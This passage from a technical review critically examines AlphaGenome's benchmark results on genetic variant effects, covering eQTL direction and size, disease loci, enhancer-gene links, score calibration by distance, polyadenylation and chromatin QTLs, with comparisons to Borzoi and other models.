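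### How much of the effect-size result is direction

AlphaGenome's predictions have a correlation of 0.50 with the measured effects when data from all tissues are pooled, but this falls to 0.10 if you ignore the plus and minus signs.

A toy case with four variants shows how this can happen:

| Variant | Observed effect | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +2 |
| B | +2 | +1 |
| C | −1 | −2 |
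| D | −2 | −1 |

The model predicts every direction correctly, but it predicts larger effects for the variants whose observed effects are smaller. Ranked from lowest to highest, the observed effects of A to D are 3, 4, 2 and 1, and the predicted effects are 4, 3, 1 and 2. Each predicted rank is off by one, so Spearman's formula gives 1 − (6 × 4)/(4 × 15), or 0.6. Without the signs, the observed sizes are 1, 2, 1 and 2 and the predicted sizes are 2, 1, 2 and 1, so the correlation is −1. A model can therefore have a signed correlation of 0.6 while ranking the effect sizes in reverse order.

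A similar calculation works for a large test. Suppose that rises and falls are equally common, that the model gets a share *p* of the directions right regardless of effect size, and that its predicted sizes are unrelated to the real ones. The signed correlation is then:

expected Spearman correlation = 0.75 × (2*p* − 1)

A model that predicted every direction correctly but chose sizes at random would score 0.75. If it got only 83% of the directions right, it would score about 0.50, the same as AlphaGenome. AlphaGenome could reach 0.50 with fewer correct directions, because it is more accurate when its scores are large, and those variants affect the correlation more.

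The same reasoning applies to the team's result for high-confidence eQTLs, whose scores are more extreme than those of about 99% of common variants. Here the correlation is 0.73 for AlphaGenome and 0.61 for Borzoi. A model that predicted every direction correctly but assigned sizes at random would also reach about 0.73, so AlphaGenome's correlation doesn't show that it predicts sizes accurately.

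The unsigned correlation of 0.10 is low partly because of the test itself. Fine-mapping rarely gives a high probability to a variant with a weak effect, so the test includes few small effects to compare with large ones. The scales also differ, because GTEx normalises each gene's expression before estimating effects. Its effect sizes are therefore relative to how much the gene's expression varies between people, whereas AlphaGenome's score is a log ratio. A variant that doubles the expression of a stable gene would have a larger effect size in GTEx than one that doubles the expression of a highly variable gene, but a perfect model would give both the same score. Pearson's correlation between the unsigned sizes is a bit higher, at 0.20, which may mean that AlphaGenome does better on the largest effects.

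Still, the paper's claim of better predictions of magnitude needs qualifying. If two variants near different genes score −0.2 and −0.8, a reader can reasonably expect both to lower expression, but the scores are very little help in predicting which has the larger effect in GTEx. A rank correlation of 0.10 means picking the larger of two effects about 53% of the time.

### Why better directions don't help to find causal variants

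This weakness with sizes probably also explains the causality result. Causal variants can raise or lower expression, so finding them with a single score requires ranking variants by the size of the score and ignoring its sign. If a variant lowers expression, and Borzoi gives it +0.3 while AlphaGenome gives it −0.3, AlphaGenome does better on the sign task, but the two models do equally well on causality.

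The ablations fit this explanation, because leaving out the mutated DNA during distillation reduced accuracy on direction much more than on causality. The student model seems to use mutated sequences mainly to learn whether expression will rise or fall.

Missed effects also lower performance more on the causality task than on the sign task. A causal variant that raises expression may get a score of zero, perhaps because it lies in a distant enhancer that the model doesn't account for. It still ranks above every expression-lowering variant with a negative score, so most of its comparisons on the sign task are correct, but on the causality task it ranks below practically every control. A model can therefore have a good auROC for direction even if it gives many causal variants scores close to zero.

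### The same pattern in other donors

An outside group has since compared the two models on people who were not in GTEx. *Evaluating sequence-to-function deep learning models for ancestry-stratified regulatory variant effect prediction* (Sun, Mews and colleagues, 2026) used blood samples from 668 participants in a study of Alzheimer's disease. Of these, 224 were African American, 209 Caribbean Hispanic and 235 non-Hispanic white.

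They first tested ordinary eQTLs, meaning every variant with a significant association, causal or not. Neither model's scores correlated above 0.138 with the measured effects in any group. Even within 3 kb of the gene's start, the models correctly predicted whether a variant raises or lowers expression only 50% to 55% of the time. Results were much better for variants with a PIP of at least 0.9. Within 3 kb of the gene's start, AlphaGenome's correlation for these variants was 0.747 in the African American group and 0.804 in the white group, though these figures come from few variants.

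Most ordinary eQTLs are probably only linked to a causal variant, so even a perfect model's scores would correlate poorly with their associations. The low figures for these variants therefore show that a list of eQTLs needs fine-mapping before anyone uses it to judge a model, not that the models failed.

Sun and colleagues also found the same split between direction and causality as the AlphaGenome team. AlphaGenome predicted direction better than Borzoi in all but one combination of ancestry and distance from the gene. At telling causal variants from distance-matched controls, the two were close:

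| Group | Causal pairs scored by AlphaGenome | Borzoi auROC | AlphaGenome auROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 79 | 0.837 | 0.820 |
| Caribbean Hispanic | 51 | 0.714 | 0.758 |
| Non-Hispanic white | 130 | 0.743 | 0.756 |

The two models' confidence intervals overlap in every group. Sun and colleagues ran a single Borzoi model, whereas the AlphaGenome team used an ensemble, so Borzoi might have done slightly better with its full ensemble.

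Both models scored highest in the African American group, but they don't necessarily predict gene regulation better in African Americans. The labels for that group were probably more accurate, because people of African ancestry tend to inherit DNA in shorter linked blocks, which makes fine-mapping more precise. Credible sets in that group held about 22 variants on average, compared with 44 in the white group and 53 in the Caribbean Hispanic group. The auROCs also depended on the choice of controls, falling to between 0.65 and 0.78 when Sun and colleagues used controls with intermediate probabilities of being causal.

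The two models also agreed much more on fine-mapped variants than on ordinary eQTLs. This suggests that their predictions reflect real features of the DNA, although the models share some training data and could make the same mistakes. Sun and colleagues recommend using the scores as one piece of evidence for choosing among fine-mapped variants, and advise against using them alone to predict effect sizes. That seems right, given the unsigned correlation of 0.10 in GTEx.

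### Twice as many eQTLs at 90% accuracy

The sign and coefficient tasks include every variant, however small its score. In practice, a researcher can keep only the variants with large scores, for which the predicted direction is correct more often. Avsec and colleagues looked for the cut-off at which 90% of the remaining directions were correct. At that accuracy, AlphaGenome covered 41% of the 17,675 GTEx eQTLs (roughly 7,200) and Borzoi covered 19% (roughly 3,400).

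This is a surprisingly large difference for two models with auROCs of 0.80 and 0.75. It can arise because accuracy falls slowly as the cut-off is lowered. For example, if one model's accuracy falls steadily from 95% for its highest scores to 75% when every variant is included, it is still 90% accurate with a quarter of the variants included. A second model that is three percentage points more accurate throughout is still 90% accurate with two-fifths of them included. The doubling therefore depends partly on the 90% target.

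Coverage is probably the most useful expression result for someone who needs reliable predictions of the direction of an effect. At the 90% cut-off, AlphaGenome makes no confident prediction for 59% of the eQTLs, even though fine-mapping gives each of them a high probability of being causal. A small score is therefore weak evidence that a variant does nothing, and Scientific American warned that AlphaGenome might predict no effect on expression where there is one.

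### Directions for disease-associated loci

Avsec and colleagues then applied the predicted directions of effect to genome-wide association studies (GWAS), which look for variants that are more common in people with a disease or are associated with higher values of a trait such as height. These studies have the same linkage problem as eQTL studies, so they usually produce a credible set of candidate variants. Even when the affected gene is fairly clear, researchers may not know whether more or less of its RNA raises the risk. A drug developer needs to know this to decide whether to block the gene's product or boost it.

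The team took 18,537 credible sets from 2,476 studies in Open Targets, a public database that links genes to diseases. For each set, they used the gene that Open Targets rates most likely to be responsible. They aligned every variant's score with the allele that raises the risk or the trait, and took its largest score in any GTEx tissue. They then combined the scores of all the variants in the set, and the result depends heavily on how they did this.

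Suppose a credible set has three variants:

| Variant | Probability of being causal | Aligned score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | +0.002 |
| B | 0.3 | −0.001 |
| C | 0.1 | +0.040 |

The looser rule takes the largest score in the set, which is 0.040. The stricter rule weights each score by the variant's probability of being causal, which gives 0.6 × 0.002 − 0.3 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.040, or about 0.005. The cut-off for 80% accuracy on eQTLs is 0.015, so the set counts as resolved under the looser rule but not the stricter one.

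AlphaGenome's scores passed this cut-off, giving a predicted direction, for 49% of the credible sets under the looser rule (about 9,100 sets) and 11% under the stricter one (about 2,000). The true direction is unknown for most of these loci, so these percentages don't measure accuracy.

The 49% is hard to rely on. The looser rule uses the size of the score to choose the causal variant, and AlphaGenome did that only moderately well on the causality task. The cut-off is also low. If the logarithm is natural, a score of 0.015 is a predicted change in expression of only 1.5%, compared with about 11% for the 90% accuracy cut-off of 0.107. There are about 31 variants for every credible set. If each harmless variant had a 2% chance of passing the cut-off, a set of 31 harmless variants would have a 47% chance of containing at least one that passed.

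*Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* (2026) used a stricter cutoff, keeping only AlphaGenome predictions with a quantile score above 0.99 or below -0.99, because the model returns small scores even when a mutation has no real effect.

The stricter rule relies on fine-mapping to weigh the variants, so 11% is the better guide to how many loci AlphaGenome can help with. That figure may be too low, because averaging shrinks the score when fine-mapping leaves the causal variant uncertain. But under either rule, the 80% accuracy may not hold at disease loci. The team calibrated it on eQTLs whose causal variant and gene were fairly certain, and at a disease locus either could be wrong. The variant might also act through splicing, or in a cell type that GTEx doesn't cover. *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across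 cell states* (Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues, 2026) describes a systematic gap between the loci that QTL studies find and those that GWAS find, which is another reason for caution.

The usual way to find the direction is colocalisation, which tests whether the same variant is likely to explain both a disease association and an eQTL. If so, the eQTL shows whether expression rises or falls. COLOC, a widely used colocalisation method, gave a probability above 95% of a shared cause for 3,132 of the credible sets, or 17%. AlphaGenome resolved fewer under the stricter rule, but the two methods mostly resolved different loci, so together they could cover up to 28%.

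AlphaGenome's main advantage is with rarer variants: in the fifth of credible sets with the lowest variant frequencies, it resolved about four times as many as COLOC. Colocalisation depends on an eQTL study with enough carriers to detect an effect, whereas AlphaGenome needs only the DNA sequence. Comparing the two methods' directions at loci that both resolve would be a simple way to check AlphaGenome's accuracy on disease associations.

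### Editing two letters of *RHD*

Changing a DNA letter in living cells avoids the linkage problem. In *AlphaGenome-enabled analysis of non-coding regulatory variants*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this for *RHD*, the gene whose protein makes a person's blood type Rh-positive. Differences in the gene's coding sequence don't fully explain why people have different amounts of this protein on their red blood cells.

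The group ran AlphaGenome on deletions and single-letter changes in the gene's introns and within 10 kb of its start, using the predictions for K562, a leukaemia cell line that expresses *RHD*. They then chose two very rare variants, 12 letters apart, just after the point where copying into RNA starts. AlphaGenome predicted a large drop in expression for the G-to-A change and a modest drop for the C-to-T change. The group made the changes in K562 cells with a base editor, an enzyme that converts one DNA letter to another without cutting both strands.

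Both edits lowered the amount of *RHD* RNA. The G-to-A edit also clearly reduced the protein on the cell surface, while the C-to-T edit reduced it less. AlphaGenome therefore correctly predicted the direction of the effect for both variants and which variant had the larger effect.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The base editor also changed other letters near the G-to-A target, and AlphaGenome predicted that each of those changes would lower expression too. The drop could come from any one of the changes or from several together. Liu and colleagues also describe the C-to-T result inconsistently. In their results section they report a marked reduction in RNA for both edits, but in their discussion they say that editing lower-scoring sites produced no meaningful change.

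The choice of variants also made the directions easy to guess. Damage near the start of an active gene often lowers its expression, so guessing "down" both times would have matched AlphaGenome. On the GTEx variants, the same guess would be right only 45% of the time.

A better experiment would edit more variants, including some that AlphaGenome predicts will raise expression and some that it predicts will have no effect. With 20 variants, half predicted to raise expression and half to lower it, a model with 90% accuracy should get the direction right for about 18. Random guessing would get at least 18 right about once in 5,000 attempts.

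## Tests on distant enhancers and on RNA ends

Both *RHD* edits were beside the gene's start, where effects are easiest to predict. The effects of variants in enhancers are harder to predict, because the gene may be far away, with other genes in between. Anyone interpreting such a variant needs to know which gene the enhancer controls.

### Switching enhancers off

The most direct way to identify an enhancer's target genes is to switch it off in living cells and see which genes respond. Laboratories do this with CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), which uses a version of the gene-editing protein Cas9 that can't cut DNA. A short guide RNA leads the protein to a chosen stretch of DNA, where a second protein attached to the Cas9 makes the chromatin close up. If a nearby gene then produces less RNA, the silenced stretch was probably helping to activate it.

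CRISPRi tests an enhancer in its normal position in the genome and, like editing single letters, avoids the linkage problem. However, it can miss enhancers that are weak or whose loss is offset by other enhancers, so some of the negative results are probably wrong.

*An encyclopedia of human enhancer-gene regulatory interactions* (Gschwind, Mualim and colleagues, 2026) combined CRISPR results for 10,356 pairs of a DNA element and a gene. The AlphaGenome team used 10,353 of them, dropping three whose genes were missing from its gene list. The gene responded in 471 pairs (about 4.5%), so random guessing would give an auPRC of about 0.045.

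This test counts towards the 26 even though it involves no variants. CRISPRi silences a whole element at once, so a model can do well by detecting that the element affects the gene, without correctly predicting the effect of changing any single letter.

### Linking an enhancer to its gene

AlphaGenome has no output that identifies an enhancer's target gene, so Avsec and colleagues inferred it from input gradients, a method that Borzoi's developers had already used. The model's input describes each position with four numbers, a 1 for the base that is present and a 0 for each of the other three. The gradient is the rate at which a gene's predicted expression changes when one of those numbers changes very slightly. It is largest at the bases that most affect the prediction.

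To score a pair, the team centred the input on the middle of the gene and calculated the gradient of the gene's predicted expression in K562 cells. They then took a weighted average of the gradient's size, ignoring its sign, over a 2,400-letter window around the candidate enhancer. A letter 300 letters from the centre of the window has 61% of the central letter's weight, and one 600 letters away has 14%. Finally, the team divided this average by the average gradient size across the whole input, to make genes with different expression levels comparable.

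One calculation gives the gradients for the entire input, so it scores every candidate enhancer of a gene at once. The team also tried a slower, more literal simulation of CRISPRi, shuffling the 2 kb around each candidate ten times and averaging the predicted effects.

Gradients have two drawbacks. When their sign is ignored, an element that lowers a gene's expression can score as highly as one that raises it. A gradient also measures the response to a tiny change, so an enhancer with several interchangeable motifs might score low even if removing all of them would have a large effect.

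### Results against Borzoi and ENCODE-rE2G

The strongest competitor is ENCODE-rE2G, which Gschwind and colleagues developed alongside the dataset. It is a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that weighs several measured features of an element and a gene to estimate the probability that the element regulates the gene. Unlike AlphaGenome, it was trained directly on CRISPR results. According to Gschwind and colleagues, it needs at least DNase-seq data from the cell type being studied and a contact map averaged over many tissues, while the extended version uses more features.

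| Method | Learns from CRISPR results? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the gene's start | No | Far below AlphaGenome |
| Borzoi | No | Below AlphaGenome, especially beyond 10 kb |
| ENCODE-rE2G | Yes | Far below AlphaGenome |
| ENCODE-rE2G, extended | Yes | Within 1% of AlphaGenome's auPRC |
| ENCODE-rE2G, extended, plus AlphaGenome | Yes | Best at every distance |

The distance baseline ranks the closest enhancer-gene pairs highest. It is a good comparison because most enhancers that CRISPRi tests confirm are close to their gene, so a method that can't beat it adds nothing useful.

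With 471 positives, an auPRC between 0.3 and 0.7 has a standard error of roughly a little over 0.02, so a 1% difference between zero-shot AlphaGenome and the extended model is too small to show which is better.

AlphaGenome's lead over Borzoi may come partly from its longer input. Any element outside a model's input received a score of zero. The input reaches about 524 kb from the middle of the gene for AlphaGenome and 262 kb for Borzoi. These zero scores can't explain a lead at 10 or 50 kb, because those distances are well within Borzoi's range.

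To build the combined model, the team added AlphaGenome's gradient score as a feature of the extended ENCODE-rE2G and repeated the whole training procedure. They also tried a larger set of AlphaGenome scores, including those for CAGE and the histone mark H3K27ac. Avsec and colleagues report that adding AlphaGenome's predictions gave the best results yet in every distance band. AlphaGenome must therefore contain some information about enhancers that the measured features lack.

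Žiga Avsec, who led the AlphaGenome project, and David Kelley of the Borzoi team both co-authored the ENCODE-rE2G paper with many others, so neither team had an obvious advantage from knowing the dataset.

ENCODE-rE2G can link enhancers to genes in any cell type with the right measurements, and Gschwind and colleagues have used it to map more than 92 million such links across 369 cell types and tissues. AlphaGenome can predict these links only in the cell types its tracks cover. But ENCODE-rE2G's inputs are measurements of the enhancer, so changing a DNA letter on a computer doesn't change its prediction. Someone studying a variant in an enhancer could use ENCODE-rE2G to find the likely target gene and AlphaGenome to predict whether the variant damages the enhancer.

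### Why distant enhancers are difficult

In 2023, Karollus and colleagues found that the leading models of the time, including Enformer, made little use of distant enhancers. When they masked all of Enformer's 196 kb input except the 1,001 letters around a gene's start, it still explained about two-thirds as much of the variation in expression as it did with the full input. The outer two-thirds of the input added only about 1% of the total.

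Distant DNA contributes less to gene regulation than nearby DNA, but not that much less. The same outer region contains about 20% of the known eQTLs within Enformer's range and about 25% of the enhancers that CRISPRi has confirmed. Karollus and colleagues also compared effect sizes. Enformer's predicted eQTL effects shrank quickly with distance from the gene, while the normalised effects in GTEx showed no systematic decline. That comparison is somewhat biased against Enformer, because eQTL studies detect only effects above a certain size and so miss distant variants with tiny effects.

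The researchers' explanation is that real enhancers become harder to pick out with distance. DNA that looks like an enhancer is spread evenly over the 100 kb around a typical gene, but the elements with strong effects cluster near its start. Suppose each 20-kb stretch contains 20 candidates. In the nearest stretch, five of them regulate the gene, and in the furthest, only one does. A model that gave no weight to any candidate in the furthest stretch would be right about 19 of the 20. Training on the reference genome does little to improve on this, because the training data don't show what happens when the elements are switched on or off. Karollus and colleagues concluded that models would need new kinds of data to handle distant elements properly.

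Karollus has since become one of AlphaGenome's developers, and the model improves slightly on its predecessors here. It leads beyond 10 kb in the CRISPRi test, and Avsec and colleagues report a "mild improvement" over Borzoi in predicting the direction and size of eQTL effects for variants more than 35 kb from the gene's start. Accuracy still falls with distance on all the eQTL tasks. They say that both AlphaGenome and Borzoi underestimate the impact of very distant enhancers, and that accurately capturing elements more than 100 kb away is still a goal. In the preprint, they wrote that the models "somewhat underestimate" this impact, but they dropped "somewhat" in the Nature article.

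Underestimating distant enhancers has little effect on a test that compares elements at similar distances, because halving all their scores would not change their ranking. It matters when someone ranks near and distant elements together or applies the same cut-off to both.

### Can one cut-off work across the genome?

AlphaGenome users often want a score above which a variant counts as important, but the team doesn't provide one. When a user asked about this on the model's forum in September 2025, a team member answered, "We do not have a recommended cutoff", and added that the right calibration might differ by variant type and modality.

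*Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth*, a July 2026 preprint by an author with no connection to Google DeepMind, tests whether a single cut-off could work. It uses data from saturation mutagenesis, in which a laboratory measures the effect of every possible one-letter change in a piece of DNA. The data come from reporter assays that Martin Kircher and colleagues published in 2019 and cover 20,549 variants in promoters and enhancers of 15 genes.

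For each element, the author compared the spread of AlphaGenome's expression scores with the spread of the measured effects, using the median absolute deviation, which shows how far a typical variant is from the median. If AlphaGenome's scores were on the same scale as the measurements everywhere, the ratio of the two spreads would be the same for every element. The table shows seven of the 15 elements, and its last column gives Spearman's correlation between predicted and measured effects within each element.

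| Gene | Distance from gene's start | Measured spread | Predicted spread | Ratio | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HBB* | 47 bp | 0.119 | 0.687 | 5.79 | 0.46 |
| *TERT* | 65 bp | 0.252 | 0.300 | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| *LDLR* | 79 bp | 0.237 | 0.137 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| *IRF6* | 9.9 kb | 0.148 | 0.060 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| *BCL11A* | 58 kb | 0.044 | 0.033 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| *SORT1* | 123 kb | 0.237 | 0.008 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
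| *MYC* | 335 kb | 0.059 | 0.012 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The median ratio is 2.26 for the eight elements within 500 bp of the gene's start and 0.10 for the five at least 10 kb away. Across all 15 elements, the correlation between distance and the ratio is −0.80. The problem is clearest for *LDLR* and *SORT1*, which have identical measured spreads, but AlphaGenome's predicted spread is 17 times as wide for *LDLR* as for *SORT1*.

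A score cut-off of 0.107 gave 90% accuracy on the direction of eQTL effects. If the scores in the *HBB* promoter followed a normal distribution around zero, almost nine in ten variants there would pass this cut-off. In the *SORT1* enhancer, a variant would need a score about 13 times the typical spread to pass. Quantile scores don't correct for this difference, because they compare each variant with common variants at all distances.

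### How far to trust the reporter data

The preprint concludes that AlphaGenome's predicted effects shrink with distance faster than real ones, but the reporter data alone can't establish this. For a reporter assay, the laboratory moves the *SORT1* enhancer from its natural position, 123 kb from the gene, into an artificial construct. The assay therefore measures how strongly a mutation affects the enhancer, but not how much of that effect reaches *SORT1* in the genome. If real effects weaken over long distances, the ratio of predicted to measured effects would fall with distance even for a perfect model. The preprint acknowledges that reporter activity may differ from the effect on the natural gene, but this problem is more serious than its conclusions suggest.

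The conclusion is probably right about the direction, because Avsec and colleagues found that AlphaGenome underestimates the most distant enhancers even in CRISPRi experiments, which leave the enhancer in place. The exact ratios are much less reliable. Only five elements are at least 10 kb away, and one of them, *BCL11A*, hardly fits the trend. The author also used a version of AlphaGenome trained on part of the genome, instead of the student model used for the published variant results, and took each variant's largest score across about 400 tracks, regardless of tissue.

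The preprint also tests ranking all 20,549 variants together by the size of their raw scores. The auROC for finding variants with a statistically significant measured effect is only about 0.56. Adjusting each score for the spread at its own element raises this to 0.59, but the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.08 to 0.14, so the adjustment may not help.

Differences in scale can't fully explain the low auROC, because adjusting the scale doesn't change the order of variants within each element, and AlphaGenome often predicts that order poorly for distant elements. The median correlation is about 0.4 for the eight promoters but only 0.13 for the five most distant elements. Noise may explain some of this difference, because the measured effects at *BCL11A* and *MYC* are small. It is a less convincing explanation for *SORT1*, where the measured effects vary widely but the correlation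 is only 0.19. The preprint's claim that AlphaGenome ranks variants well within a locus holds for some promoters, but its own results don't support it for distant enhancers.

However, its assessment of AlphaGenome on the *TERT* promoter seems too harsh. The cancer mutation C228T has the largest measured effect of the 777 variants there. AlphaGenome ranks it 14th, in the top 2%, and predicts the direction of its effect correctly. That would be good enough for most people choosing variants to study in the laboratory.

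A shared cut-off is less of a problem for predicting the direction of an effect. Avsec and colleagues found that, among eQTLs whose scores passed the 90% cut-off, accuracy was similar at all distances. But far fewer distant variants passed it, so a low score is even less informative for a variant 100 kb from the gene than for one nearby.

For distant variants, the accessibility score may be more useful than the expression score. In the miscalibration preprint's separate analysis of 4,800 control variants near 12 genes, the spread of expression scores fell about 25-fold between the promoter and 100 kb away, while that of accessibility scores fell only about twofold. This makes sense because accessibility depends mostly on the DNA around the variant, so the model doesn't need to connect the variant to a distant gene. The accessibility score can't identify the affected gene, so the user still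 needs a tool such as ENCODE-rE2G for that.

### Predicting where the RNA ends

Polyadenylation involves much shorter distances. In a gene with several cutting sites, cutting near the start of the final untranslated stretch (at a proximal site) gives a shorter RNA, and cutting further along (at a distal site) gives a longer one. Biologists call this choice alternative polyadenylation, and it doesn't usually change the protein.

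AlphaGenome has no output for cutting sites either, and its training included no polyadenylation data. But its predicted RNA-seq coverage indirectly shows which sites are used, because coverage drops after each site in proportion to how much of the RNA ends there. Avsec and colleagues add up the predicted coverage in the 400 letters before each site and compare the totals for proximal and distal sites.

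For example, a gene with two sites might have a predicted coverage of 100 before the proximal site and 25 before the distal one, so a quarter of the RNA continues past the first site. A variant that weakens the proximal site might raise the distal coverage to 50. The ratio of proximal to distal coverage would then fall from 4 to 2, and the score, which is the absolute change in the ratio's base-2 logarithm, would be 1. If the variant instead halved the gene's overall expression, both coverage values would halve and the score would be 0. The ratio therefore separates a change in polyadenylation from a change in expression. For genes with more than two sites, the score is the largest change across all ways of dividing the sites into a proximal and a distal group.

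The team first tested how well the models predict the use of distal and proximal sites in normal DNA, using a similar ratio. AlphaGenome's Spearman correlation with GTEx data was 0.894, compared with 0.790 for Borzoi. This is a big improvement in predicting differences between genes, but a model can learn which genes favour their distal sites without learning how changing a single letter of DNA affects the use of those sites.

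### The paQTL test

The variant test, which follows the one Linder and colleagues built for Borzoi, contains 613 causal paQTLs and 1,950 controls. The controls match the causal variants in distance to the nearest cutting site and in gene expression.

Most causal variants have several possible controls. The team picks one control at random for each causal variant, calculates the auPRC, repeats this 100 times and averages the results. Half the variants in every round are causal, so guessing scores 0.5. If the team used all the controls, guessing would score about 0.24.

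| Distance from the cutting site | Borzoi | AlphaGenome | Lead | Relative improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 kb | 0.621 | 0.629 | 0.008 | 7% |
| Up to 50 bp | 0.727 | 0.762 | 0.035 | 15% |

The standard error of each score within 10 kb is about 0.02, more than twice AlphaGenome's lead. Averaging over 100 rounds doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because every round uses the same causal variants and only the controls change. Both scores are closer to what guessing would score than to a perfect 1, so neither model reliably identifies paQTLs over this range.

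AlphaGenome's lead of 0.035 within 50 bp is more convincing, although still not certain. It would be only about two standard errors even if all 613 causal variants were that close to a site, and some are further away. The gap is somewhat more reliable than these standard errors indicate, because both models score the same variants. AlphaGenome was ahead at every distance the team tried, but these leads are not independent evidence. Each wider range includes all the variants in the narrower ones, so a real advantage close to the sites would produce a lead in all of them.

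It makes biological sense that results are better close to the site, because the cell recognises a cutting site partly by a short motif just before it, usually AATAAA in the DNA. When the team changed letters one at a time, AlphaGenome's predictions were sensitive to changes in this motif. The model could detect variants that create or destroy the motif, though it sometimes underestimated their effect on expression. A variant thousands of letters away can't damage the motif, so the model has to rely on weaker signals.

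The team compared AlphaGenome only with Borzoi, not with the average of Borzoi and two specialist models that Linder and colleagues had found to work better near the cutting sites. Testing that average on the same variants would show whether AlphaGenome can replace the specialists or would predict better when averaged with them.

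## Tests on chromatin, protein binding and reporter assays

AlphaGenome and Borzoi both identified paQTLs more accurately when the variant lay close to a cutting site. Most variants that change accessibility or protein binding lie in the stretch of DNA where the laboratory measures the effect. AlphaGenome predicts these effects much better than effects on gene expression, and it beat ChromBPNet and Borzoi on every QTL test of accessibility or binding. In reporter assays, which test DNA outside its natural place in the genome, it does no better than the older models unless researchers fit its outputs to data from the same assay.

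### How laboratories measure these QTLs

Researchers find caQTLs and dsQTLs in the same way as eQTLs, except that they count how often the enzyme cuts within each open stretch of chromatin instead of measuring a gene's RNA. In people with one copy of each allele, researchers can also compare the two alleles inside the same cells, because a sequencing read that covers the variant shows which chromosome it came from. Age, health and sample handling affect both alleles equally, so they can't explain a difference between them.

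Researchers identify bQTLs using ChIP-seq, which pulls out DNA attached to a chosen protein. The bQTL tests here use data from a pooled ChIP-seq experiment on SPI1, a transcription factor important in immune cells. The laboratory mixed cells from many people, pulled out the DNA attached to SPI1 and checked whether either allele of a variant was more common there than in the original mixture. If an allele makes up 50% of the mixture but 70% of the SPI1-bound DNA, SPI1 probably binds it more strongly than the other allele.

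Local effects are easier to predict than expression because fewer steps separate the mutation from the measurement. When a mutation breaks a motif, the protein no longer binds and the chromatin around it closes. To predict expression, a model must also work out which gene the element controls, how much the gene depends on it and whether other enhancers make up for the loss. The labels for local effects are probably better too, because the causal variant is easier to identify. An open stretch of chromatin is usually only a few hundred letters long and contains few common variants, whereas the variant behind an eQTL could lie anywhere within hundreds of thousands of letters. Models also have more training examples of local effects, since a single cell type has tens of thousands of open stretches but only around 20,000 protein-coding genes.

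### Results across ancestries and cell types

Avsec and colleagues took six datasets from the ChromBPNet paper, four of them from lymphoblastoid cell lines.

| QTLs | Cells | Tests | AlphaGenome track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba dsQTLs | 70 lymphoblastoid lines | Causality, effect size | GM12878, DNase-seq |
| European caQTLs | About 100 lymphoblastoid lines | Causality, effect size | GM12878, DNase-seq |
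| African caQTLs | About 100 lymphoblastoid lines, six ancestry groups | Causality, effect size | GM12878, DNase-seq |
| Microglia caQTLs | Immune cells of the brain | Effect size | Suppressor macrophages, DNase-seq |
| Smooth muscle caQTLs | Muscle cells of the coronary arteries | Effect size | Left atrium of the heart, ATAC-seq |
| Yoruba SPI1 bQTLs | 60 lymphoblastoid lines | Causality, effect size | GM12878, SPI1 ChIP-seq |

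On the accessibility datasets, Borzoi was the best outside model at identifying causal variants, and ChromBPNet was the best at predicting effect sizes. AlphaGenome beat both on both tasks, regardless of the donors' ancestry. The team used the 501-letter window score for both AlphaGenome and Borzoi.

AlphaGenome's correlation with measured effect sizes is on average 8.0% higher than ChromBPNet's across the five accessibility datasets. On the African caQTLs, AlphaGenome's correlation is 0.74, which means it explains 55% of the variation. If its lead there was average, ChromBPNet's correlation would be about 0.69, and it would explain 47%.

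That is a modest gain, but ChromBPNet is a specialist in accessibility, which accounts for only two of AlphaGenome's 11 output types.

ChromBPNet also uses a separate bias model to correct for the enzymes' cutting preferences in ATAC-seq and DNase-seq, a correction AlphaGenome lacks. The enzymes cut some short sequences more readily than others, so a mutation can change the number of cuts without changing how open the chromatin is. Avsec and colleagues trained AlphaGenome on the counted cuts and list better bias correction as future work.

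The missing correction probably helps AlphaGenome only a little in these tests. It could help because a variant that changes the enzyme's cutting would do so in both the training data and the QTL data, but the preference affects only the few letters around a cut, and the score adds up the signal over 501 letters. Laboratories had measured the lymphoblastoid caQTLs by ATAC-seq, yet the team predicted them slightly better from a DNase-seq track, made with a different enzyme, than from AlphaGenome's ATAC-seq track for the same cell line.

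The results for microglia and smooth muscle are more surprising, because ChromBPNet's developers had trained models specifically for those cells. AlphaGenome outperformed those models using tracks from related tissues, which suggests that related cells use many of the same motifs to open their chromatin.

However, the team chose the tracks for these two tests by checking which best predicted the measured effects on the development chromosomes. The test variants lie on other chromosomes, so the result is valid, but most users have no caQTL data to guide such a choice. Someone studying coronary artery muscle might not think to use a track from the heart's left atrium, and another track could give worse predictions.

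### Direction and size

The next table compares Pearson's correlations between AlphaGenome's predictions and the measured effects, with and without their signs.

| QTLs | Signed | Unsigned |
|---|---|---|
| GTEx eQTLs | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| African caQTLs | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| SPI1 bQTLs | 0.55 | 0.12 |

For caQTLs, the score is a reasonable guide to the size of an effect as well as its direction. If the sizes were roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.45 would mean that the higher-scoring of two variants has the larger effect about 65% of the time. That is far from perfect but useful for choosing which variants to study first.

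For SPI1, the same calculation gives only 54%, so AlphaGenome's score predicts fairly well which allele the protein binds more strongly, but hardly predicts the size of the difference. This may be partly due to the experiment. An allele that already makes up 95% of the mixed DNA can rise by at most five percentage points, however strongly SPI1 binds it. Unless the effect sizes correct for this, two variants with equally strong effects on binding can have very different measured values. The test also contains few small effects, as with eQTLs.

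Avsec and colleagues also used in silico mutagenesis to see which DNA letters the predictions depended on. For variants with large effects, the important letters generally formed a motif that the variant had altered. Among the caQTLs, one altered motif was that of NF-κB, a family of transcription factors active in immune cells. Among the bQTLs, the altered motif was often SPI1's own. These are selected examples, but they fit what biologists know about how these proteins affect chromatin.

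### The CAGI5 challenge

A massively parallel reporter assay avoids the linkage problem, because the laboratory makes each mutation itself. The laboratory places a short piece of DNA beside a reporter gene and adds a barcode, a short sequence that identifies the piece and appears in the reporter's RNA. Activity is the number of RNA barcodes divided by the number of DNA barcodes. If the normal piece produces 200 RNA barcodes for every 100 in the DNA, and a mutated piece produces 100 for every 100, the mutation halves the activity.

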